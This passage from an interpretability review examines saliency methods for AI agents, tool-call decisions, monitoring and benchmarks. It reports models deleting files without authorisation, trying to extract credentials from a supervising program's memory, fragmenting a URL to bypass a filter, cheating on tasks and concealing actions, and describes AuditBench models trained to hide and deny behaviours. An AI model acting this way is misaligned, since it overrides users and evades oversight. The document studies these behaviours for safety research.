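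The deception features may still reveal something about the model. When the researchers had it continue the conversation as the user, it wrote questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the model recognised the discrepancy afterwards and associated its own report with deception. A monitor that searched the whole transcript for active deception features would have flagged the right episode but suggested the wrong cause. However, the evidence for the benign explanation is the graph itself, and Anthropic describes no test in which it suppressed "ends in 91" to see whether the model would report 492.

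### Crediting features with a later outcome

An attribution graph explains one token, but an agent's user may want to know which features helped it complete a task. The outcome may come thousands of tokens later, and ordinary backpropagation cannot trace it back to those features. The model picks each token from a probability distribution, and this choice is discrete, so gradients cannot pass through it. The correctness of the final answer is also binary and has no gradient.

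Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it trains a policy, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, borrow its solution. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient, has the model write out solutions and scores each outcome, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each token gets an advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. If A_k is the advantage of token k, and IG_{i,k} is the integrated-gradients value of feature i for that token's log-probability, the saliency value of feature i is

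IPG_i = average over the written solutions of Σ_k A_k × IG_{i,k}.

The method takes the gradient with respect to the network's activations and keeps the weights fixed, whereas reinforcement learning would use such a gradient to change the weights.

Suppose a model solves half of its problems, and every token in a solution has an advantage of 0.5 if the answer was correct and −0.5 if it was wrong. A feature for "check the sum" adds 0.4 to the log-probability of the text in correct solutions and 0.1 in wrong ones. Its value is (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.075. A feature for English grammar adds 2.0 in both kinds of solution, so its value is zero. Ordinary saliency for the next token would rank grammar far above checking the sum, because grammar has a larger effect on which words the model writes.

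Li and colleagues tested the method on language models that solve mathematical and scientific problems, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the values over a small set of questions, multiplied the activations of the highest-ranked neurons or features by a constant, and had the models answer again. They report that this could improve reasoning, and that their values approximated the effects of interventions better than the values from competing methods did. Besides correctness, they used the length of the solution as an outcome, and an agent's developer could use task completion.

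Because the method averages over questions, it identifies features that generally help, which may not be the ones that decided a particular case. The formula as Li and colleagues print it may also miss planning, because it credits each activation only through the token written at the same step. The "rabbit" feature acted at the line break but affected a word several tokens later through attention, so crediting it properly would require including the gradients of those later tokens too.

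### Why "discuss" prevents a tool call

The choice of whether to call a tool is easier to study, because it is visible in the first token many models produce. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-8B, which begins every tool call with a special marker. They wrote pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb, and kept only those in which the model called a tool for one verb, such as "write", and answered in text for the other, such as "discuss". They used 500 pairs, 300 for the analysis and 200 for testing.

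The researchers used activation patching to locate the decision. When they copied the layer 24 activations at the last position of the prompt from a "write" request to its "discuss" partner, the model called the tool in every test pair. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of request to get a single direction, the tool-call vector. Adding it to "discuss" requests raised the marker's average logit from 25.11 to 32.50, slightly above its value on "write" requests (32.28), and the model called the tool every time. Subtracting it from "write" requests stopped every call.

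The vector also worked in settings unlike the ones it came from. Gong and colleagues tested it in long customer-service conversations from the τ²-Bench benchmark, where the model had at least 16 tools. Adding the vector made the model call a tool at 70.0% of the points where it would otherwise have written text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of tool calls. Random vectors of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions. Lower success rates than on the original pairs are expected because those pairs were selected for a clean contrast.

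The researchers found that the instructions describing the format of a tool call already make the model likely to call a tool. With a neutral request, the probability of a call was 85% with these instructions and close to zero without them. When the instructions were present, an analysis verb such as "discuss" lowered the probability to 0.4%. So "discuss" suppresses a default, and "write" mostly leaves it in place rather than activating features that demand a tool.

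To find the features responsible, Gong and colleagues used transcoders on the four layers where the vector forms. They scored each feature by

κ = (average activation on "write" requests − average activation on "discuss" requests) × weight,

where the weight is how far the feature pushes the activations along the tool-call vector. Features that were more active on "discuss" requests contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active on "write" requests.

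The score is a saliency value with a "discuss" request as the baseline, and changing the baseline can change its sign. Suppose a suppressing feature has an activation of 1 on a "write" request and 5 on a "discuss" request, with a weight of −0.5. Its score is (1 − 5) × (−0.5) = 2, so it counts in favour of the tool call. With a baseline of zero, its score is 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, so it counts against the call. The format instructions explain why the model calls tools so readily, but they get no credit with a "discuss" baseline because they are the same in both requests. The lower activation of the suppressing features explains why the model called a tool on the "write" request and not on the "discuss" request.

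Setting the five strongest suppressors to zero raised the call rate on "discuss" requests from 0% to 25.5%. That is a large effect for five features out of 655,360, but most of the suppression remained.

Gong and colleagues then looked at how later layers turn the decision into the marker. One feature in layer 34, near the end of the network, responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions in the prompt. For each "discuss" request, they replaced this feature's activation with its value from the paired "write" request and changed nothing else. The model called the tool in 37.0% of the 200 test pairs. It did so in 6.5% when they replaced a control feature instead, and in 41.0% when they replaced the output of the whole MLP layer.

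Measured by the call rate, a single feature thus accounts for most of that layer's effect on the decision. The rate counts only the requests in which the marker became the most likely token, so the figures do not mean that the feature carries 90% of the layer's effect on the logit. The comparison is also weak because it uses only one control feature. And the feature does little to explain why the model called a tool. Adding the tool-call vector at layer 24 restored the feature's activation almost to the "write" level, so it seems to pass on a decision made in earlier layers. A saliency method applied to a late layer would rank the feature highly and miss the suppressors.

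The researchers repeated the analysis on six other models, and suppression outweighed promotion in all of them. The vector transferred less well in some models. In Granite-3.3-8B, it controlled only 43.0% of decisions about new kinds of tools. The study covers only whether the model calls a tool, not whether it picks the right one or fills in the details correctly.

### Calling tools too often

On the benchmark When2Call, models usually call a tool when they should, but often call one when they should not. For example, a model asked to play music may call the music service without knowing which song the user wants. A default in favour of tools may also explain this common fault, which Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied in six models in *To Call or Not to Call*.

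They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and recorded the features at the last position of the prompt. They selected one group of features that were more active when the model went on to call a tool, and another that were more active when it asked the user for more information. Five or fewer of these features usually predicted the decision about as well as all the activations in the layer. Shi and colleagues then computed a margin m, which is the average activation of the first group minus that of the second, and fitted a linear probe with m as its only input:

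probability of a call = σ(βm + β₀).

When the two groups were equally active, Qwen3.5-4B called a tool 89% of the time. If only the balance between the groups mattered, β₀ would be zero and this figure would be 50%. The probability of a call fell to one half only at m = −0.533, where the features against calling were clearly stronger. This neutral point was negative in all six models.

The researchers calculate the correction from the fit. Adding −β₀/β to the margin cancels the offset, so they steer the model by that amount, weakening the features for calling and strengthening those against it. They don't use the benchmark's correct answers to tune the steering strength. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions before and after steering.

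| Model | Tool needed | Tool not needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0 → 91.8 | 37.8 → 51.1 | 69.8 → 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 → 91.7 | 37.6 → 54.6 | 69.9 → 75.0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91.7 → 86.7 | 34.7 → 45.9 | 66.0 → 68.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0 → 89.9 | 41.7 → 45.8 | 69.3 → 70.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2 → 99.2 | 5.6 → 5.6 | 57.1 → 57.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 98.6 → 89.8 | 2.3 → 9.4 | 55.2 → 53.6 |

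The correction helped four of the six models, but even the best of them still called a tool in nearly half of the cases where it shouldn't have. It had no effect on Gemma-3-4B and made Gemma-3-1B worse. In both Gemma models, the selected features hardly separated justified calls from unjustified ones, so they were of little use for steering. Telling the model to ask when details are missing prevented many more wrong calls than the correction did, but it also prevented many correct ones. In Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered accuracy by 28.7 percentage points when a tool was needed.

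I think the evidence is too weak to support Shi and colleagues' interpretation of β₀ as a bias that does not depend on activations. The fit uses only the selected features, so β₀ also absorbs the effect of everything left out, including other features that are active on every prompt. The format instructions in the study by Gong and colleagues would have this effect, since they make a call more likely whatever the user asks. Equal averages also need not be a neutral point, because a unit of activation may affect the output more in one group than in the other. The successful steering doesn't show where the preference comes from, because pushing against the call direction should reduce calls whatever the source. The offset itself is fairly robust, however, and appeared in 34 of 36 cases when the researchers retrained the autoencoders with different settings.

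Under either interpretation, saliency values leave out any preference already present at the baseline, so a list of features for and against a call could be accurate and still not explain why the model calls too often.

### Destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

The studies so far concern harmless choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, instead examines agents that took actions their users had not authorised, such as deleting files without being asked or overwriting another developer's work. The analyses used earlier versions of the model, in which Anthropic believes such behaviour was more frequent and severe.

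The section on recurring methods describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The researchers report that "in some cases" they found causally important features by computing gradients of the model's outputs with respect to feature activations. They thus applied the method this reference has described for smaller agents to one of the most capable models of its time. Their one-sentence description doesn't specify which outputs they used or whether they multiplied the gradient by the activation.

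For the main experiment on destructive actions, the researchers instead chose candidate features and directions whose names suggested that they might be relevant, then tested them by steering. They cut off real transcripts of programming sessions just before a destructive action and let the model continue while they added a direction to its activations at every token.

Steering the model with directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for negative emotions such as "frustration" and "paranoia", and for character traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. Without steering, the positive-emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless continuations of similar transcripts. This agreement makes it more likely that the directions affect the model's behavior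 in ordinary use. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think.

### A feature that suppresses the action it names

In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the file system for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature the researchers named "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, and most active when the model proposed reading that memory.

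Strengthening this feature made the search for credentials much rarer, although one might expect the opposite. The model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also made the search less common, but here the model didn't consider the memory at all and worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the unwanted action more likely, and a larger one made it less likely because the model refused instead.

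Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature represents the action, which makes the model more likely to think of it, and also represents that the action is bad, which can trigger a refusal once the activation is high enough. As support, the researchers note that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, so this is weak support, and the increase in refusals is better evidence.

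A simple function shows what this does to saliency values. Let z be the feature's activation, and let the logit for the unwanted action minus that for the alternatives be

F = 2z − z².

When z is 1, F is at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero and gradient times activation gives the feature a value of 0. Setting z to 0 lowers F to 0, so ablation and integrated gradients both give the feature a value of 1. Raising z to 2 also lowers F to 0. All of these results are correct, but anyone who saw only the value of 1 would probably expect strengthening the feature to increase the action.

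If z is instead 0.5, the gradient is 1. A small increase in z raises F, as the positive sign suggests, but an increase to 2.5 lowers F to −1.25. A second-order correction would reveal the curve in this example. In a real agent, the reversal may come from a refusal mechanism that is inactive at the current activation, in which case no derivative at that point will show it. Detecting it requires steering at several strengths in both directions. Counting refusals separately also helps, because a single rate of unwanted actions would not distinguish an agent that refused from one in which the idea never arose.

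The steering curves also have limits. The researchers plotted the curve for the credential search from a single transcript, and steering adds a direction at every token, whereas natural rises in activation are brief. However, they report that the suppression appeared at strengths well below those that make the model incoherent.

### Changes over training

Anthropic also tried to explain how the model's behaviour had changed during post-training, the stage that turns a network trained to predict text into an assistant. The researchers had the versions from before and after this stage continue transcripts cut off before a misaligned action. After post-training, cheating on tasks and excessive initiative were more common, while deception and destructive actions were somewhat less common.

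The researchers found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in its activation over training, so the results don't clearly support the obvious hypothesis that features promoting the first group had become more active. The features' effects often changed too. In the terms of the cut network, both A and F had changed, as may have happened with the coin in CoinRun, so a feature could become more active and still contribute less.

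This failure to find a relationship is weaker than evidence that none exists. The base model's behaviour in such transcripts is also hard to define, because the later model wrote the opening parts of the transcripts. The researchers had more success with the much simpler method of searching the training data for commands or phrases from the unwanted behaviour. In some cases, they found examples that had directly reinforced that behaviour.

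### What a monitor could conclude

Developers want to use features to catch bad actions as they happen. The simplest monitor would raise an alarm when a feature such as "unsafe and risky code" is highly active, but this can happen when the model takes the action, refuses it, or merely mentions the subject. In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. A "policy violation" feature was active when the model first tried to write the setting and again when it acknowledged that the classifier was right.

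Adding a signed saliency value would show whether the feature currently favours the action, which would help separate an influential feature from an idle one. It still wouldn't predict what happens if the activation rises further, and a threshold chosen on one version of the model may be wrong for the next. I would therefore use both numbers only to choose which transcripts to read.

Anthropic used activations in roughly this way during training. It flagged a transcript if a feature's activation reached the top 1% of a reference set. A language model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. In one episode they found, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be graded on.

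Later system cards rely more on translating activations into words. In Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a network called a natural language autoencoder turns the activations at a token into a short description. During one test, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked its first attempt to reach a web address. In its visible reasoning, the model proposed checking whether the network was reachable, but its next command split the address into fragments. The description of those tokens was "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". Anthropic warns that such descriptions can be invented, and that even a correct one shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it acts on that concept. The card's steering experiments concern the model's awareness of being tested or graded.

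Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, uses the same kind of description in its analysis of the model's internals but does not repeat the steering tests on destructive actions. It lists a pattern, seen in some transcripts, in which the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the descriptions suggested that it had already decided. If that is right, saliency values computed at the end of the reasoning would come too late to find the cause. Confirming this would require an intervention before the reasoning began.

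*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the emotion directions in the April card may represent features of the model's situation rather than emotions, such as how few options remain or how closely someone is watching. These features would correlate with emotions because people describe situations in emotional language. Steering with "paranoia" would then work because it resembles a situation that calls for care. This would explain why "perfectionist", which is a trait and not an emotion, has the same effect. It would also fit a result elsewhere in the card, where a direction for "desperation" rose before the model cheated on a task it could not solve, even though negative emotion seemed to prevent another kind of misconduct.

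Peiris points out that the card reports no emotion measurements for the two episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. Anthropic instead relied on features such as "avoiding suspicion" and on verbal descriptions of activations. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion directions in those episodes. If activity along the emotion directions doesn't change while the concealment features are active, a monitor based on emotions would miss concealment.

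The test is easy to run and worth running, but a flat result would not show that situations explain the destructive actions as well as emotions do. "Situation" is also broad enough to fit almost any pattern after the fact. Deciding between the two explanations would require directions for specific situations, such as "few options left", and transcripts in which the situation occurs without the emotion or the emotion without the situation. Steering with each direction in those transcripts would show which of them changes what the agent does.

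## Checking saliency values against known causes

Nobody knows the cause of a large model's destructive actions, so explanations in terms of emotions or situations are hard to verify. Researchers can test a saliency method more strictly on a network where they already know the cause of the behavior, usually because they put it there.

### What a test needs

The experimenter must know the cause without using the saliency method being tested. For example, an experimenter who identified the cause with gradients cannot use it to test a gradient method, since the same error could affect both. The test also needs a second concept that usually occurs together with the cause but has no effect on the output. Suppose the toy driving agent sees a pedestrian sign next to nearly every obstacle, but the sign doesn't affect its network's output. A sound method should attribute the output to "obstacle ahead"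 and give the sign a value close to zero. Without the sign, a method could pass by ranking the most active concept first.

If the experimenter knows which concepts are causes, the simplest scores for the test are precision and recall for the k concepts with the largest saliency values. Suppose four of a layer's 100 concepts affect the action, and three of them are among the top five. Precision is 3/5, the share of the top five that are causes, and recall is 3/4, the share of the causes that are in the top five. Both change with k, whereas the AUROC does not need a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cause ranks above a randomly chosen non-cause, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

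If the experimenter has no list of causes but can intervene on each concept, the usual score is the rank correlation between the saliency values and the measured effects of the interventions. This score can mislead when the interventions miss a cause. For example, if two concepts are each enough to produce the action, ablating only one has no effect, so a saliency method that credits both will appear to be wrong.

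The remaining scores change many concepts at once. One keeps the top k concepts, replaces all the others with their activations from a contrasting input, and reruns the network:

share kept = (output with only the top k − output with none) / (full output − output with none).

The reverse test replaces the top k concepts and keeps the rest, which gives the share of the behaviour lost. In the braking example, the output is F = max(0, 2a1 + a2 − 1), and all three activations are 1 on the original input and 0 on the contrasting one. Keeping only the obstacle concept preserves half of the output, but replacing only that concept loses all of it. If either of two concepts is enough by itself, as in F = min(1, a1 + a2), keeping one preserves the whole output and replacing one loses none of it. A ranking can therefore do well on one of the two curves and badly on the other.

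The area under the curve summarises it in one number. For the braking example, the area under the share-kept curve is 0.67 if the obstacle ranks first, the wet road second and the inert sign last. It falls to 0.50 if the wet road ranks first and the obstacle second, and to 0.33 if the sign ranks first and the obstacle second.

### A game with a hidden rule

In the Game of Hidden Rules, the experimenter sets a rule and the agent must work it out. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a version with two possible rules. The agent sees a board of nine objects, each with a position, shape, colour and size, along with up to eight earlier moves and whether the game accepted them. On each move it picks an object and puts it in one of four buckets. The correct bucket depends only on the object's shape, and for every shape it differs between the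 two rules. Triangles, for example, belong in bucket 3 under one rule and bucket 2 under the other. The first move is therefore a guess, and its outcome reveals the rule. In the episodes that Tan and colleagues show, the agent starts with one rule and switches if the game rejects its move.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at the points where the agent chooses an object and a bucket. For each concept, such as "the agent chooses a circle", they selected the features with a precision of at least 80%, meaning that the concept was present in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active. Recall, the share of decisions involving the concept in which at least one selected feature was active, averaged 78.5% for the four shapes and 100% for the four buckets.

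The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive than it looks. When at least one selected feature for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because each feature adds false alarms to the group. The autoencoder has more than 8,700 features, and one that is rarely active can reach high precision by chance. The bucket is also part of the action, and Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly to predict the agent's action logits, so it was likely to have features for buckets whatever caused the agent's choice.

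Some individual features correspond more closely to the hidden rule. One is active when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected for a first guess. Another feature is active when the agent correctly puts a square in bucket 2, which only one of the rules allows.

Colour, size and position would be good alternatives to test, because the agent sees them but the rule ignores them. But Tan and colleagues did not check how well the features match these properties, and they did not ablate or patch any feature. Their results show that the hidden layer represents the chosen shape and bucket. This tests whether concepts can be found, not whether saliency values are correct. If colour and position vary independently of shape, an agent that makes no mistakes after its first move must be using shape, but a particular "circle" feature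 may still have no effect on its actions. An agent may also succeed without using what the rule names, as the CoinRun agents showed when they ran past the coin.

An experimenter could run a proper test in the same game by replacing the "circle" features' activations with those for a star just before the agent chooses a bucket. If the agent relies on these features, it should choose the star's bucket. Recolouring the objects should not change the agent's choice of bucket or the saliency values of the shape features.

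### Changing the state of the game

Jiang and colleagues named neurons with formulas and tested some of these names by editing what the agent observes. In LunarLander, the neuron that contributed most to firing the left engine had a formula that mainly required the craft to be well to the right of the landing pad. At a horizontal position of 0.27, the neuron's value was 4.00 and the agent fired the left engine. When they changed the observed position to −0.24, the value fell to −4.48, which the network treats as zero, and the agent fired the main engine instead.

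They did the same in Blackjack, with the dealer showing a 9. Changing the player's hand from 20 to 14 switched off the neuron for hands of 17 to 21, and the agent changed from sticking to hitting. In another case the player had 15, and changing the dealer's card from 9 to 5 switched off a neuron for strong dealer cards and made the agent stick.

These edits confirm that each neuron responds to the named condition in the states tested, and that the condition affects the action. They do not show that the effect passes through the neuron, because a new hand changes the activations of many neurons, and any competent player would hit on 14 whichever neurons it relied on.

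Based on the published figures, the neuron probably could not have changed the decision alone for the hand of 20. Its activation was 2.04, and each unit of activation adds 0.21 in favour of sticking, so it contributed about 0.43 to the difference between the two Q-values. With no ace to count as 11, hitting on 20 loses in 12 cases out of 13, so its expected reward is at most −0.85, while sticking has a positive expected reward. If the agent's Q-values are close to these true values, they differ by at least 0.85, and the agent would still stick without the neuron's 0.43. A neuron for hands of 6 to 10 is more likely to have changed a decision alone. On a hand of 6, it contributed 0.94 in favour of hitting, and the two actions' expected rewards are closer together than on a hand of 20.

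A test of the neuron itself would leave the hand at 20 and set the neuron to zero, or change the hand to 14 and hold the neuron at 2.04. The CoinRun researchers did something similar to the first test when they edited the network's weights so that it could no longer detect buzzsaws. Edits to the game, like those Atrey and colleagues made, are still useful for checking names and for finding explanations that depend on an object's place on the screen.

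### Networks built around a known circuit

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carry out a task inside a network. Researchers often check a method against a circuit that others worked out by hand. Zhang and Wang, for example, report that their second-order correction helped recover the attention heads in two such circuits. But people found these circuits partly through patching experiments and may have missed some parts, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with a known cause.

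The alternative is to build the circuit. A tool called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The circuit is then known exactly, but most of the network's weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of which came from Tracr programs.

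Gupta and colleagues first assign each step of the program to a part of the new network. During training, they replace a step's result on one input with its result on another, in both the program and the network, and penalise any difference between the two outputs. With this penalty alone, spare parts of the network, which aren't assigned to any step, can still affect the output. Suppose the correct output is 3x + 2 and the assigned part computes it correctly, but one spare part adds x and another subtracts x. The network passes every test of the assigned part, but replacing one spare part's activation would change the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replace the spare parts' activations during training and penalise any change in the output. They trained their main models until each passed both kinds of test on all the validation data.

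Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of these networks, scoring each by its AUROC for separating the connections known to matter from the rest. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than plain attribution patching. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC. The gradients in these networks were very small, probably because of the long training. This is the saturation error described earlier, and averaging the gradients along a path appears to have solved it.

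Passing this test shows only that a method can find a circuit in a small network that performs one task. The true circuit is also less certain than the construction suggests. When Gupta and colleagues set the activations of spare parts to zero instead of replacing them with values from other inputs, the output changed. The training allows spare parts to contribute a constant, and setting them to zero removes that constant. A saliency method with a baseline of zero could therefore correctly credit a spare part, and the benchmark would count this as an error.

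These scores also measure only whether a method finds the right place in the network. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on *InterpBench* to create a benchmark for the next step, explaining what each part of a circuit does.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes one network with a built-in circuit and four ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit, it measures the share of behaviour kept by circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The behaviour is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the answer to a contrasting prompt. CPR is the area under the curve of this share against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and a constant 1, so a CMD of zero means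 that circuits of every size behave like the full model.

The table gives the AUROC for the built-in circuit and the CMD for the task of completing a sentence with the right name.

| Method | Built-in circuit, AUROC | GPT-2, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Activation patching, each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, each connection | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
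| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Integrated gradients did well throughout. Activation patching measures each connection's effect exactly and gave the best result on GPT-2, yet it did worse than random scores on the built-in circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many connections together. Random scores should average 0.5 on the built-in circuit but got 0.44, so small differences in that column mean little.

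The benchmark's second part tests concepts rather than connections. The researchers write down a simple procedure that the model might follow and look for the features that represent one of its variables. In two-digit addition, the variable could be the 1 carried from the units to the tens. To test a candidate feature, they give the model 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and replace the feature's value with its value from 30 + 47, which does not. If the feature represents the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

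Sparse autoencoder features did no better here than ordinary neurons. In Llama-3.1, on multiple-choice questions, the variable was the position of the correct answer. Changing selected neurons produced the expected answer in 66% of cases on average across layers, compared with 58% for selected autoencoder features and 77% for trained directions. The trained directions have an advantage because they were trained to pass this test. Liu and Chen showed with planted pathways that directions trained to change the output can also succeed through parts of the network that are normally inactive.

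For the carried 1, every method did no better than chance in Gemma-2 and had only slight success in Llama. Mueller and colleagues point out that these models may have no such variable. A person adding on paper carries a 1, but a model may add in another way. A failed test can therefore mean either that the method missed the concept or that the concept was never there.

### Later results and the problem of overshoot

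In a competition based on the benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging several methods' scores improved results, as did dropping connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, but no method was clearly best. One entry had an excellent CMD of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 and a poor 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. In the part on concepts, one team improved results further by training more flexible, non-linear features. Arad and colleagues warn that such features may be flexible enough to find a variable that the model does not contain.

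The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led the benchmark in September 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns one score per component. At each training step it draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k components with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores to make the correct answer more likely.

A CPR of 5.6 means that the reduced models favoured the correct answer far more strongly than the full model. In the earlier green-light example, F was 1 with the light and 2 without it, so a ranking that puts the light last keeps 200% of the behaviour. CPR rewards this ranking even though the ranking omits a real cause. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and also note that CPR gives little weight to small circuits. A random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 only because its curve rises from 0 to 1 between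 the last two sizes, which are half of the components and all of them.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) adds two scores based on removal. The first, "kill", is the share of behaviour lost after replacing the top components. The second, "net", is the kill score minus the average damage to other tasks. If removing a circuit destroys 90% of a model's ability to complete names and an average of 10% of its ability on other tasks, the net score is 80%. This penalises methods that pick components the model needs for every task.

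JuntaLearner accounts for backups, which single ablations miss. Suppose the toy agent has a backup with activation b = 0.8 × (1 − a1) and the output is F = a1 + b. When a1 = 1, the backup is inactive and F is 1. Ablating a1 activates the backup, so F falls only to 0.8. If the experimenter also holds b at zero, F falls to 0, showing the full effect of a1. JuntaLearner learns which sets of components have the largest effects, and can hold a random selection of later components at their original values while it measures those effects.

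The name task in GPT-2 has well-known backup heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched components in the usual way, the backup heads had an effect of 0.74 and the primary heads only 0.14. When they averaged over sets of components and held some later ones fixed, the primary heads had an effect of 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60. On the benchmark's public test data, a single run of JuntaLearner beat the circuits published for *Matryoshka attribution* on kill, net and CMD. Which method leads therefore depends on whether the score measures strong performance or similarity to the full model.

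### When the score prefers the worse circuit

The share of behaviour kept can also favour the wrong circuit when nothing overshoots. Computing it requires replacing the signals from outside the circuit, which gives the remaining parts unusual inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this affects comparisons between circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked on new prompts how often it gave the full model's answer or, on one task, a correct answer. Among circuits found by four existing methods, the circuit that did worse on the new prompts had the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

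The kind of replacement mattered a great deal. Geng and colleagues altered the known circuit of one *InterpBench* network by swapping some of its connections for others, then compared the altered versions with the original. When they replaced signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 1.1% of comparisons. When they used zeros, it did so in 71.7%, and the higher-ranked circuit matched the model's answers less often by an average of 61 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat biased against zeros, because the check on new prompts also used activations from other prompts. But a 61-point gap is too large to dismiss, and anyone who removes concepts in order of saliency should repeat the test with more than one kind of replacement.

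### Models trained to hide a behaviour

Researchers can't yet build a complete circuit into a large language model, but they can train a behaviour into one and see whether an investigator discovers it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version praises everything that Anthropic's researchers show it but treats other people normally. Another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only on the given tests. The researchers also trained the models to deny their behaviour when asked.

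The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times per target for each tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many opening passages for the target to continue as plain text, and did not examine the target's internals. Sparse autoencoder features helped little with any type of target.

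They did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. Features related to AI governance prompted the investigator to ask about policy, and its successes rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8. Several other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the tool showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a relevant clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

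This tests the tool and the investigator together, so either may have caused a failure. It also provides little evidence about saliency values, because the tool listed the strongest features on 50 general prompts, many of which may not have triggered the hidden behaviour, and did not measure the features' influence on any output. In a fairer test, researchers would take a suspicious answer, compute each feature's saliency value for that answer relative to an ordinary one, and give the investigator the resulting list.

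A success would show that the tool can lead an investigator to a true description of the behaviour, but not that the listed features cause it, because training a behaviour into a network doesn't reveal how the network produces it. Success also depends on how the model was trained. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour and given the milder training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, the same tools did slightly worse than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours trained in so narrowly may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

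### Randomising the network

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for saliency maps of image classifiers that does not require a known cause. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and computed the maps again. A map that explains what the network learned should change when those weights are replaced. Some popular methods produced almost the same maps, largely because the maps traced the edges of objects in the image.

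The same test works for hidden concepts, and the cut network makes it more precise because we can randomise only F and leave A, the concepts and their activations unchanged. In the first toy agent, activations of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.8 gave "daylight", "obstacle ahead" and "wet road" saliency values of 0, 2.0 and 0.8. With random weights of 0.5, −1.0 and 0.5, the values become 1.5, −1.0 and 0.4. Ranking the concepts by activation fails the test because the ranking stays the same when F is randomised.

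With sparse autoencoders, the comparison should include only the active features. If 64 of 8,192 features are active, gradient times activation gives the other 8,128 a value of zero both before and after randomisation. The two lists would then look similar even if the values of the active features were unrelated.

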